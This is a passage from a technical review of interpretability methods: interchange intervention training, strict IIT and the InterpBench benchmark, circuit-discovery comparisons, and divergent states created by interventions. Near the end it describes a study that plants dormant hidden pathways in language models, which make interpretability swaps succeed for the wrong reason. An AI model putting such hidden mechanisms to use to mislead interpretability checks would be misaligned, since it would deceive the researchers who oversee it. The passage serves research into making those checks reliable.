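IIT clearly helps with new sizes, and combining both methods works best throughout. But for new directions and lengths, IIA never gets above 12%, so the program describes even the best network poorly on those inputs. Geiger and colleagues also found that the results depended substantially on which activations they aligned and how they formed the training pairs, and there is little theory to guide these choices.

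### Same behaviour, different internals

The third task is the most relevant to distortion. In MQNLI, a set of artificial sentence pairs, the network must predict whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "every baker happily eats some stale bread" contradicts "some angry baker does not eat some bread". The high-level model first computes the relation between the two verb phrases, where a verb phrase runs from the adverb to the object. Here, happily eating some stale bread entails eating some bread. The model then combines this relation with the rest of the sentences to get the answer.

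Ordinary fine-tuning gives BERT about 90% accuracy on this task, and an earlier analysis with frozen weights had found that BERT partly represents such relations between phrases. Geiger and colleagues guessed that BERT would solve the task if they taught it to represent the relation fully. They aligned the relation with the activation vector above the first sentence's verb and tried six layers. From layer 6 upwards, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA to nearly 100%. Accuracy was lower when they aligned the relation with the first few layers.

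Data augmentation also solved the task. The researchers put the verb phrases from one example into another and used the program to label the result. BERT's accuracy became perfect, but its IIA stayed very low.

This gives two networks with the same architecture and practically the same behaviour. The same program produced the training labels for both, for edited sentences in one case and edited activations in the other. Only one of the networks stores the relation in the location that the program's alignment assigns to it.

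A low IIA shows only that the vector above the verb does not play the assigned role in the augmented network. That network might still compute the relation but spread it over several words, since nothing in its training favoured one position. IIT and augmentation may have produced different computations, or much the same computation stored in different places. In either case, an account of what each part of the IIT network does would poorly describe the augmented network.

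### Later uses

*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied typed swaps to spelling. Most language models process text in chunks of several letters, without direct information about the letters in each chunk. For string reversal, the high-level model has one variable per letter. If the base is "abc" and the source is "def", a swap can replace the base's third letter with the source's first, which changes the correct output from "cba" to "dba". The researchers reserved 16 numbers for each letter in the first layer of T5-small, a small language model, and trained it with the task loss and the IIT loss weighted equally.

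On chunks absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 0.25% to 28.01% at reversing strings and from 2.91% to 72.63% at unscrambling words. Models that read one letter at a time were still far more accurate at plain reversal, reaching up to 99.09%. The IIT models did best on tasks that required combining spelling with context, such as correcting "actuall" to "actual" or "actually" depending on the sentence.

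The gains on unseen chunks required an extra step. Huang and colleagues averaged each letter's 16-number vector over 2,000 training examples and wrote these averages into the network wherever an unfamiliar chunk appeared. This only works if the vectors have a known location and mean the same thing in every position, so it is decent evidence that the network uses the trained structure.

A medical application gave weaker results. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained a network to predict blood sugar after breakfast in people with type 1 diabetes. Their high-level model was a physiological simulator with 13 variables, such as the amount of glucose in the stomach, and the network had one module for each variable. They removed some terms from the simulator's equations because their form of IIT could not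 handle its feedback loops.

With this amended simulator, IIT lowered the average error at all four prediction times, from 30 minutes to two hours. But the ranges overlapped, and with only 30 test patients, all simulated, Esponera and Cinà did not test for statistical significance. With the original simulator, none of their four network designs improved on every measure at every time. The loss never reached zero, but its value for each module showed which parts of the physiology the network matched least well, chiefly glucose in the blood and tissues.

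More recent papers often use the same swaps to train something other than the network under study. *CAuSE* (2025) trains plain-language explanations for multimodal classifiers with an IIT loss, which penalises differences between two models' output probabilities after matching interventions. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and uses the swaps to train an invertible function that re-expresses its activations.

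### The case for building structure in

Defenders of IIT can point out that every explanation of a computation involves choosing variables. Geiger and colleagues argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that anyone who explains a system in computational terms commits, at least implicitly, to some causal interpretation of it. IIT makes that commitment explicit and trains the network so that it holds.

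The 2022 form of IIT also avoids a danger of searching for structure after training. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search in a frozen model can succeed by linking two unrelated activation directions, one that only distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. Even when the search allows only linear maps, the swap can work although the model never links the two directions. This form of IIT fixes the coordinates beforehand and copies them unchanged, so it has no learned map that could create such a link.

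The training can also improve networks. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can directly improve models. IIT, which Potts helped to develop, fits this description well. Someone who knows part of a task, such as how the pointer works, can specify that part and let the network learn the rest from data. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer, and that the safety gains so far seem to come mostly from behavioural testing and practical adjustments to training.

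This case is strong when people know a correct program and will use the trained network itself. It is weaker when the program is uncertain, because IIT does not test whether the program is right. Esponera and Cinà warn that if the starting knowledge is wrong, the method will align the network with the wrong model. Huang and colleagues expect that biases in the high-level model would probably grow stronger in the network. Someone who studies the trained network to learn about diabetes would mostly recover what the simulator's designers believed.

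### What a loss of zero guarantees

Zero loss implies causal abstraction. The loss for a single pair is never negative, so the sum can be zero only if every term is zero. If a term is zero only when the network's answer equals the program's, the two answers must agree for every pair in the sum, which is the condition for causal abstraction. The converse is false, since the "p and q" network has perfect IIA but positive loss. A network can therefore satisfy the condition without reaching zero loss, which is convenient because real training never gets the loss exactly to zero.

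The guarantee covers only the pairs summed in the loss. For the digit task, IIT without typed variables reached an IIA of 99.47% on training images but only 16.88% on test images, where digits appeared in corners they had not occupied in training.

It also covers one variable at a time. When the high-level model has several variables, Geiger and colleagues give each its own loss, and zero on all of them does not settle what happens when two swaps occur together. Suppose a program adds x and y, and a network has one unit h₁ that holds x and another, h₂, that holds y. Suppose the network also keeps separate copies of x and y and outputs

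h₁ + h₂ + (h₁ − x)(h₂ − y)

The last term is zero in every ordinary run and after any single swap, so both losses are zero. With the base (1, 2), setting h₁ to 4 and h₂ to 5 together should give 9, but this network outputs 9 + 3 × 3 = 18. The example is contrived, but adding joint swaps to the training would rule it out with little extra computation.

There is some evidence that pairs of interventions are informative in practice. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes a network that disturbs its own components and learns to predict the effects, without a researcher supplying a high-level model. The network predicted the effects of untried interventions better when it had learned from disturbing pairs of components as well as single ones.

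The loss, like IIA, compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the same point about its own training signal, which uses only the high-level model's output under an intervention, not that model's variables, mechanisms or causal graph. For ReaSCAN, the loss checks whether a swapped "colour" leads to the right moves, but not whether the network then finds the object and computes the distances in the same order as the program.

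### What the training identifies and what it leaves open

IIT determines more about a network's representation than unsupervised disentanglement does. Suppose two sources give V different values that lead to different answers for some base. If the loss is zero, the activations in P must differ between the two sources, since otherwise the network would give the same answer for both. P therefore holds every distinction in V that can affect the output. The researcher also knows where P is and which variable it represents, so there is no uncertainty about the order of the variables. A code that mixed size and brightness in each coordinate would normally fail, because swapping one coordinate would change both.

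However, P may also contain other information. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) calls a block of hidden variables identified when the learned block contains all the information about it and nothing else. IIT does not enforce the "nothing else" condition. Two handwritten 5s can produce quite different activations in a quadrant, as long as the later layers treat both as a 5.

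IIT also does not determine the code in which P stores its variable. Let a be the activations in P, r the activations beside it, and F the rest of the network, so that the output is F(r, a). Now store g(a) instead, where g is any invertible function, and have the next layer undo it:

F(r, g⁻¹(g(a))) = F(r, a)

Every ordinary run and every swap gives the same output as before, so the loss is the same. In the network that adds three digits, the first unit could hold 7 − 2(x + y) instead of x + y. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the swap would insert −11, the next layer would turn it back into 9, and the answer would still be 12. A layer can usually account for a linear recoding like this in its weights, but a complicated recoding would need spare capacity. Typed swaps reduce this freedom somewhat, because if activations can move from one corner to another, the later layers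 must use the same code for both.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, divide a network state into blocks, with one high-level variable per block, and determine which invertible changes of coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Researchers can recode the state within each block, and then reorder the coordinates if they wish, as long as they update the alignment to match, but any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

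Their example of a harmful change starts with two bits, x₁ and x₂, each in its own block. The change replaces x₁ with y₁, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree, and keeps y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting a block to a fixed value, and recovering x₁ takes both coordinates.

But a change that mixes blocks can leave a particular abstraction intact. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and each high-level variable records whether the two bits in its block differ. If the change flips both bits of the first block whenever x₃ is 1, whether they differ stays the same. All swaps therefore still work, although the first block now contains information about x₃, which belongs to the second. So IIA can be perfect even when one variable's block contains information from another's.

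The choice of code inside a block is harmless for someone who only swaps whole blocks, which Zaghw and colleagues call the stable units of intervention, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret a single coordinate or transfer an edit to another network. In a small experiment, they trained a reference model and ten other autoencoders on artificial data, and four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to use. After they fitted a map between corresponding blocks, edits from the reference model worked in all four with only slightly more error. This was much easier than it would be for two language models, because the architecture matched the process that generated the data. The theorem also assumes that the blocks cover the entire state, whereas an IIT alignment usually leaves out a large part of the network.

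A good score also does not show that the chosen program is the only one that fits. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that researchers can align many different algorithms with the same network. If the network was trained with IIT, researchers have at least a reason to prefer the program it was trained to match.

That reason doesn't apply to a network without this training. The standard ResNet18 matched the pointer program on only 20.60% of swaps between test images, and the augmented BERT solved MQNLI without keeping the relation above the verb. To find out whether that BERT computes the relation at all, a researcher would have to freeze its weights and search the network for it.

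## Strict interchange intervention training: computation outside the aligned parts

Researchers have several methods for searching a frozen network, but these are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for a network trained in the ordinary way. Networks trained with IIT seem good for testing these methods, since the researcher chooses the answer beforehand. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, set out to build a collection of such networks. They found that IIT often left some of the computation outside the intended parts, and they added a penalty to remove it. Their comparison of IIT with and without the penalty is the most direct evidence on whether IIT leaves computation unseen.

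### Why IIT misses unaligned parts

IIT swaps only the activations aligned with a variable. Training still changes the weights of the unaligned parts, because they take part in the base run, but these parts can influence the output in any way that keeps the answers after aligned swaps correct.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three nodes that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose the aligned node a holds 3x + 2, an unaligned node u holds x, another unaligned node v holds −x, and the network outputs a + u + v. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, the possible swaps include these:

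| Activations replaced | Network's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 + 1 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| a | 14 + 1 − 1 = 14 | 14 |
| u | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 5 |
| v | 5 + 1 − 4 = 2 | 5 |
| u and v | 5 + 4 − 4 = 5 | 5 |

IIT only swaps a, so IIA is 100%, as it was for the adding network with the cancelling units c and d.

Swapping u and v together does not expose the problem, because replacing everything except a with source activations is the same as running the network on the source and replacing a with its value on the base, which IIT already covers. In a network like this one, only swapping some but not all of the unaligned nodes exposes the problem.

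### The strictness loss

The new method, strict IIT or SIIT, keeps the IIT loss and the normal task loss and adds a strictness loss:

L(θ) = Σ Loss( y_b, N_θ(b, U ← s) )

Here the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s, y_b is the correct answer for the base, and U is an unaligned part that the algorithm picks at random. Replacing U's value with its value from any source should leave the answer unchanged. This resembles the consistency requirement from disentanglement research, under which only a factor's own coordinates may affect it. The corresponding score, strict IIA, is the share of these swaps that leave the output unchanged.

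To see what the loss does in the example, give u and v adjustable weights, so that the network outputs a + αu + βv. The normal task loss only requires α = β, because the two contributions then cancel. After a swap of u alone, the output is

3b + 2 + αs − βb

which equals 3b + 2 for every pair only if αs = βb for all values of s and b. That is possible only if both weights are zero, so the strictness loss removes the cancelling pair altogether.

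The original algorithm updates the network's parameters three times per batch, once for each loss. The IIT and task losses count equally, while the strictness loss has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. When Gupta and colleagues varied this weight on four tasks, low values reduced strict IIA and high values reduced IIA. There is evidently some trade-off between the two, at least in short training runs.

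### Eighty-six small transformers

The networks in InterpBench are transformers, the type of network used in most language models. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately.

Gupta and colleagues mostly took their high-level models from Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns programs in a small language called RASP directly into transformer weights. A compiled transformer follows its program by construction, so researchers can check an interpretability method's findings against the known mechanism. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most of the weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, and that these transformers often have more layers than they need. A method could do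 well or badly on them because of these unusual properties.

InterpBench therefore uses each compiled transformer as the high-level model for a new transformer trained by gradient descent. The new transformer has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some of the new heads have no role in the program. InterpBench matches each compiled head with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each compiled MLP with the new transformer's MLP in that layer.

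Of the 86 networks, 85 come from compiled programs for small tasks such as removing repeated words or checking whether a word's length is odd. The other performs indirect object identification (IOI), completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Its high-level model simplifies a mechanism that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One part finds the repeated name, the next passes this on, and the last raises the scores of all other names.

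The paper's evaluation covers 16 of the compiled programs and IOI. For these 16 main networks, training continued until both IIA and strict IIA reached 100% on a separate validation set, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. The researchers added the remaining 69 networks later.

### What plain IIT left outside the circuit

A circuit is the parts of a network that carry out a task, together with the connections between them. Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks for comparison, in the same way but with the strictness weight set to zero. These plain IIT networks also reached an IIA of 100%. The researchers then swapped one part at a time and counted how often the output changed. For tasks with a numerical answer, they counted only changes of at least 0.05.

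In plots for seven randomly chosen tasks, parts outside the intended circuit consistently had large effects in the IIT networks but almost none in the SIIT networks. The most that swapping any such part changed in the SIIT networks was 9% of outputs, in a numerical task, and the next largest effect was 4%. In every other task, including IOI, it was 1% or less. Parts inside the circuit had far larger effects, and in 11 of the 16 main tasks, swapping any of them changed nearly every output.

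This is good evidence that perfect IIA does not make a high-level model complete. Many of the IIT networks computed something outside the circuit, although nobody designed them to. The extra heads gave them the spare capacity to do so, but most networks trained with IIT have spare capacity, and a large language model has far more.

The result also shows that the problem is at least partly fixable. The strictness loss requires only a list of the unaligned parts and the correct answers, not an understanding of what those parts compute. But the list would be very long for large models, and InterpBench provides no evidence about how well the training would work on them.

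### What strict training still allows

An unaligned part can still contribute a constant. Suppose the aligned node holds only 3x and an unaligned node always holds 2. The network computes 3x + 2 correctly, and swapping the unaligned node's value replaces 2 with 2, so the strictness loss is zero. Missing this constant is fairly harmless, because it carries no information about the input.

Inputs outside the task are a greater concern. If the task only uses x from 0 to 9, an unaligned node could hold x − 9 for larger x and 0 otherwise. The node would have no effect in training, but for x = 12 it would make the network output 41 instead of 38, and a person relying on the high-level model would get no warning.

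Zero ablation, which replaces activations with zeros, can expose constant contributions. In the example with the constant 2, it would turn the answer 5 into 3. Gupta and colleagues applied it to the 16 main networks, one part at a time, and found that some unaligned parts had significant effects. The worst case was a task that compares the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, where ablating the median unaligned part changed 75% of outputs. In a second numerical task the largest effect was 43%, and in the other 14 tasks it was about 11% or less. The researchers concede that the intended circuits may not describe these networks entirely accurately. They also point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, because the network may never produce those zeros itself.

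Mean ablation, which inserts a part's average activation instead, had almost no effect when the researchers replaced one unaligned part at a time. When they replaced all of them at once, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks and fell to 0% on the task of computing what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". Accuracy on that task rose to 84% when they accepted errors of up to 0.25, but that is a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

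They attribute the drop to the sensitivity of numerical tasks and to the unfamiliar states that such a large replacement creates. Both explanations are plausible, but some unaligned parts must still vary with the input. If they were all constant, replacing them with their averages would change nothing. The variation may be harmless when only one part is replaced.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, identify a possible cause. When training swaps only one unaligned part at a time, the others are always intact. Two spare heads could do the same job as a head in the circuit, and a later layer could discard whichever spare disagreed after a swap. They call this backup behaviour, and although they did not show that it happened, a small example shows that the strictness loss permits something like it. Suppose four unaligned nodes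 u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂ all hold x, and the network outputs

a + (u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)

Any single swap leaves one of the brackets at zero, so strict IIA is 100%. But with base 1 and source 4, swapping u₁ and v₁ together adds 3 × 3 and changes the answer from 5 to 14.

They address this by including each unaligned part in the swap with a probability of 50%. In this example, a quarter of the random draws would reveal the extra term. Gupta and colleagues trained the 69 later networks this way, and also combined the three losses into a single weight update. These networks came close to 100% on both scores, but not all reached it. For instance, the one that counts how often each symbol occurs has a strict IIA of 99.6%.

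In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took ten of the later networks and replaced everything outside the intended circuit with activations from other inputs. Between 97.3% and 100% of the answers stayed the same. This test would miss nodes whose effects cancel each other out, and it is not strictly comparable with the mean ablations on the first 16 networks. Still, together with the high strict IIA, the result suggests that little task-relevant computation remains outside these circuits on ordinary task inputs.

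### How realistic the networks are

A known circuit is useful for testing methods only if the network around it resembles the networks people want to study. Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with transformers of the same size that had learned the same tasks without swaps. They first compared the weight distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

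The other comparison used ACDC, a circuit discovery method. ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on one connection at a time, and removes the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The researchers ran it at many thresholds and replaced the rejected parts with their average activations. If two networks respond similarly to ACDC, their accuracy should rise and fall at the same thresholds.

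| Network | Difference in weights from ordinary training (one task) | Correlation with ordinary training under ACDC (five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Gupta and colleagues consider the gaps between IIT and SIIT too small to interpret. Networks trained with either method are clearly more like ordinary networks than Tracr's compiled networks are. Circuits were also harder to recover with ACDC in the SIIT networks than in the compiled ones, as one would expect from more realistic test material.

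But neither comparison shows that the networks organise their computation in an ordinary way. A histogram of weights doesn't show which parts work together. They also measured how often swapping a part changed the output, which is more revealing. In GPT-2 small, swapping a part of the published IOI circuit changed the output in only 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside the circuit, and some parts outside mattered more than some inside. (These averages leave out one MLP, which changed almost every output but which the original analysis of the circuit had not studied.) In the SIIT network for the same task, swapping any part inside the circuit changed between 48% and 100% of outputs, and swapping any part outside changed at most 0.1%.

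This contrast arises partly because each step of the trained-in IOI circuit occupies a whole layer. But GPT-2 probably also spreads the work over many parts that can partly replace one another, as the researchers suggest. The strictness loss gives researchers a definite answer to test against by training away this redundancy, which is one of the main reasons natural circuits are hard to find.

### Which discovery methods did best

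Gupta and colleagues ran five discovery methods on the 16 main networks. Besides ACDC, they used two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or connections to keep. The other two were edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection at once, and EAP-IG, which improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between two inputs. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit above a randomly chosen connection outside it. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

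ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no statistically significant difference between them, and the version of subnetwork probing that works on connections was close behind. ACDC clearly beat the version that works on nodes (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between these two methods. Plain EAP came last.

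The training may partly explain this ranking. The researchers found unusually small gradients in the SIIT networks, possibly because training had continued until both scores reached 100%. Small gradients could put plain EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage they would not have on an ordinary network, but they did not seem to hurt EAP-IG.

### Whether success on trained-in circuits carries over

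Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and each performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many at once. They still describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that cannot recover an accurate circuit here will not give faithful results on the largest language models. This is a reasonable starting point, since the networks are small and the intended circuits are clean. But it assumes that SIIT adds no difficulties of its own, and the small gradients may be one such difficulty.

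Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained their own IOI network with SIIT and tested discovery methods on it as well as on ordinary language models. They had no true circuit to compare with for the ordinary models, so they measured how far circuits of various sizes differed from the full model in their preference for the correct answer, where 0 is best.

| Method | AUROC on the trained-in circuit (higher is better) | Distance on IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Distance on IOI, Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
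|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact edge patching measures the effect of replacing each connection separately, while EAP only estimates it. Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small but did worse than random guessing on the trained-in circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. A researcher who had screened methods on the trained-in circuit would have rejected the one that scored best on GPT-2 small. Plain EAP did well on the trained-in circuit but came last on the 16 main InterpBench networks, so rankings can differ even between networks trained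 with SIIT.

The first column of the table measures agreement with a known circuit, and the others measure agreement with a model's behaviour. A method could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the table does not show that exact patching found the true circuit in GPT-2.

Researchers still use trained-in circuits because they have few alternatives. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls benchmarks with circuits known by construction the clearest established source of ground truth for locating circuits. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench to test a method that fits sparse linear regressions to recorded activations, without interventions. On the 16 main networks and IOI, the method recovered circuits about as accurately as EAP-IG, with much less computation.

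That result is useful, but InterpBench may make a regression-based method look more accurate than it is. Regression, like a probe, can identify information as part of the computation when the network doesn't use it. According to Gupta and colleagues, the strictness loss pushes unaligned parts towards being constant on task inputs, which would leave less unused information to cause such errors.

Some evaluation has also shifted from the benchmark to ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on *MIB*. It gives scores on the trained-in circuit for the older methods but not for the new entries, so the competition ranked the new entries only by how well their circuits reproduced the behaviour of ordinary models.

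Geng and colleagues tested whether scores of that type identify the better circuit. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods and checked how often a standard score ranked higher the circuit that reproduced the network's answers less well on new inputs. This happened in 8.7% of pairs on ten InterpBench networks and in 18.0% of pairs on four tasks in ordinarily trained language models. The tasks and candidate circuits also differed, so the gap has several possible causes, but the error rate measured on networks with trained-in circuits clearly understated the rate in the ordinary models.

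The known circuits still helped in this study because the score sometimes ranked a worse circuit above the trained-in one. On an ordinary model, nobody could have been sure that the rejected circuit was the intended mechanism. But the experiment also exposed a weakness in the benchmark's labels, since SIIT aligns heads and MLPs, not the connections between them. When Geng and colleagues converted the circuits into connections, they found that the 30 connections InterpBench listed for one task could leave out some of what the aligned parts did, so they kept all 587 connections leading out of those parts to reproduce the circuit's answers. For IOI, they did not find a conversion that worked. A discovery method that includes unlisted connections may therefore score lower for finding a real part of the model's computation.

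On present evidence, InterpBench is better for finding faults in a method or score than for certifying one. If a method fails on it, the training may be the cause, so the failure needs an explanation before anyone rejects the method. Success shows that the method can recover a single clean circuit, but a language model may not contain one. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the trained models more like language models by training several known circuits into one transformer so that they shared an MLP. They hoped that single neurons would then be used for several tasks, as they are in language models, but did not get to check whether this happened.

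## Interventions that put a network in states it never reaches on its own

An interchange intervention combines activations from two runs, and the result may be a combination that no single input produces. For instance, the training step that corrected the "p and q" network used hidden values of 0.45 and 0.5, a pair that none of the network's four inputs produces. A network may behave differently in such a state than on ordinary inputs. If so, a successful swap is weak evidence about how the network normally works, and training on swaps could weaken that evidence further.

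In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a state divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce. They show that common interventions often create divergent states and try to work out when this matters.

### How far common interventions move a network

Swapping coordinates between two natural activation patterns can produce one that the network never reaches on its own. Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a disc of radius r. One input gives the rightmost point, (r, 0), and another gives the top point, (0, r). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps always stay within the natural range only if every value of each coordinate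 can occur with every value of the others. For a convex range, one without dents or holes, this means a box with sides parallel to the axes. Correlated activations usually break this condition.

They also measured the shift in language models for three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts.
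- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation vector with the autoencoder's approximation of it. They compared 2,000 vectors from the same model.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns a linear alignment map while the model's weights stay frozen, swaps some of the new coordinates, and converts the result back. They compared 1,000 vectors from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

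Grant and colleagues mainly measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to form another. For all three methods, the distance between edited and natural activations was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They do not conclude that the methods are invalid, because some divergence does not affect the claim a researcher wants to make.

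### Harmless divergence

An intervention can put a network in a state it never reaches on its own without changing its output. Suppose a layer receives h₁ and h₂ and computes h₁ − h₂ and 2h₁ − 2h₂. Adding 1 to both h₁ and h₂ changes neither result, so later layers behave as before, even if no real input to the network produces the new pair. Or suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation, while its size normally depends on some other variable. Changing the activation from 2 to 5 may create a combination of size and variable that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

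Whether such a change is harmless depends on the claim. Adding 1 to h₁ and h₂ doesn't affect a claim about what the layer computes as a whole, but it does affect one about how much h₁ contributes by itself. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. A swap in an unnatural state can support the claim that a pathway does something, but calling it "the" pathway also requires that the network use it on ordinary inputs.

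### A decision flipped through a silent unit

Divergence is harmful when it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway: a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They show this with a circuit that receives four activations and has three hidden units. The units use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

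u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The circuit chooses class A if the score u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Score |
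|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The patch flips both B states to A, as a researcher would hope. But the first state flips entirely through u₃, which is zero in every natural state. Someone who looked only at the decision would think the patch had worked through the circuit's normal mechanism.

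Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural A states as a check. The decision then no longer flips, which they take as confirmation that divergence caused the original effect. But the check is less conclusive than it looks, because the network can misclassify an average of natural states. The nearest mixture here is the average A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit also scores as zero.

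### Dormant changes

A patch can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They extend the circuit to three classes and add a context-dependent number v. The score is now u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃ for class A, always 0.25 for class B, and u₃ + v − 1 for class C. The circuit outputs the class with the highest score, or A if A and B tie for highest.

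After the patch, the first B state has u₃ = 0.5 and scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C. If v is 0.5, the circuit chooses A and the patch seems to have worked. If v is 1, C scores 0.5 and the circuit chooses C. In every natural state u₃ is zero, so C scores v − 1 and can win only if v exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with a low v would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing it in several contexts, but they concede that nobody can test every context.

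### Evidence from language models

Real models contain parts that matter more after an edit. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, some attention heads seem to act as backups for the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested two ways of finding the eight known backups. It reports that ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely separated the backups from other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew once the main heads were gone raised the AUROC to 0.94.

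These heads may not all be hidden pathways. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from an opposition that already exists in the unedited model, rather than from a new mechanism that the edit activates. Some heads normally push against the answer, and they push less when the heads they oppose are removed.

Edits to the rest of a network can also change how a circuit performs. Geng and colleagues made small and large changes to a published circuit for comparing years, without changing its size, and scored the resulting circuits. When they replaced signals outside the circuits with activations from other prompts, the worse of two circuits scored higher in 4.4% of pairs. When they used zeros instead, this rose to 53.4%, with the same circuits and the same test of which was better. In a further experiment, they selected 100 cases where the worse circuit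 persistently scored higher. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking in 96 of them.

The most direct study of hidden pathways is *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), in which Liu and Chen planted them in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt, so ordinary behaviour is unchanged. Switching them off shows exactly which interventions depend on them. The study extends *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which showed that a swap can succeed through a normally dormant direction.

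Liu and Chen then trained DAS maps on the altered models. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of successful swaps got more than half of their effect from the pathways. For the fourth kind, which kept every neuron within its normal range, the share was 6% to 25%. In a second task, on subject–verb agreement, the shares for the first three kinds were lower in every model, ranging from 7% or less in GPT-2 to between 47% and 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The share for the fourth kind was higher than in the pronoun task in three of the four models. The DAS loss rewards correct outputs however they are produced, and in the pronoun task the planted pathways were often the easiest way to produce them.

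Measuring divergence where the swap takes place did not identify these cases. In the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. A better test restricts each neuron in later layers to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This test worked well for the first three kinds of pathway but was unreliable for the fourth.

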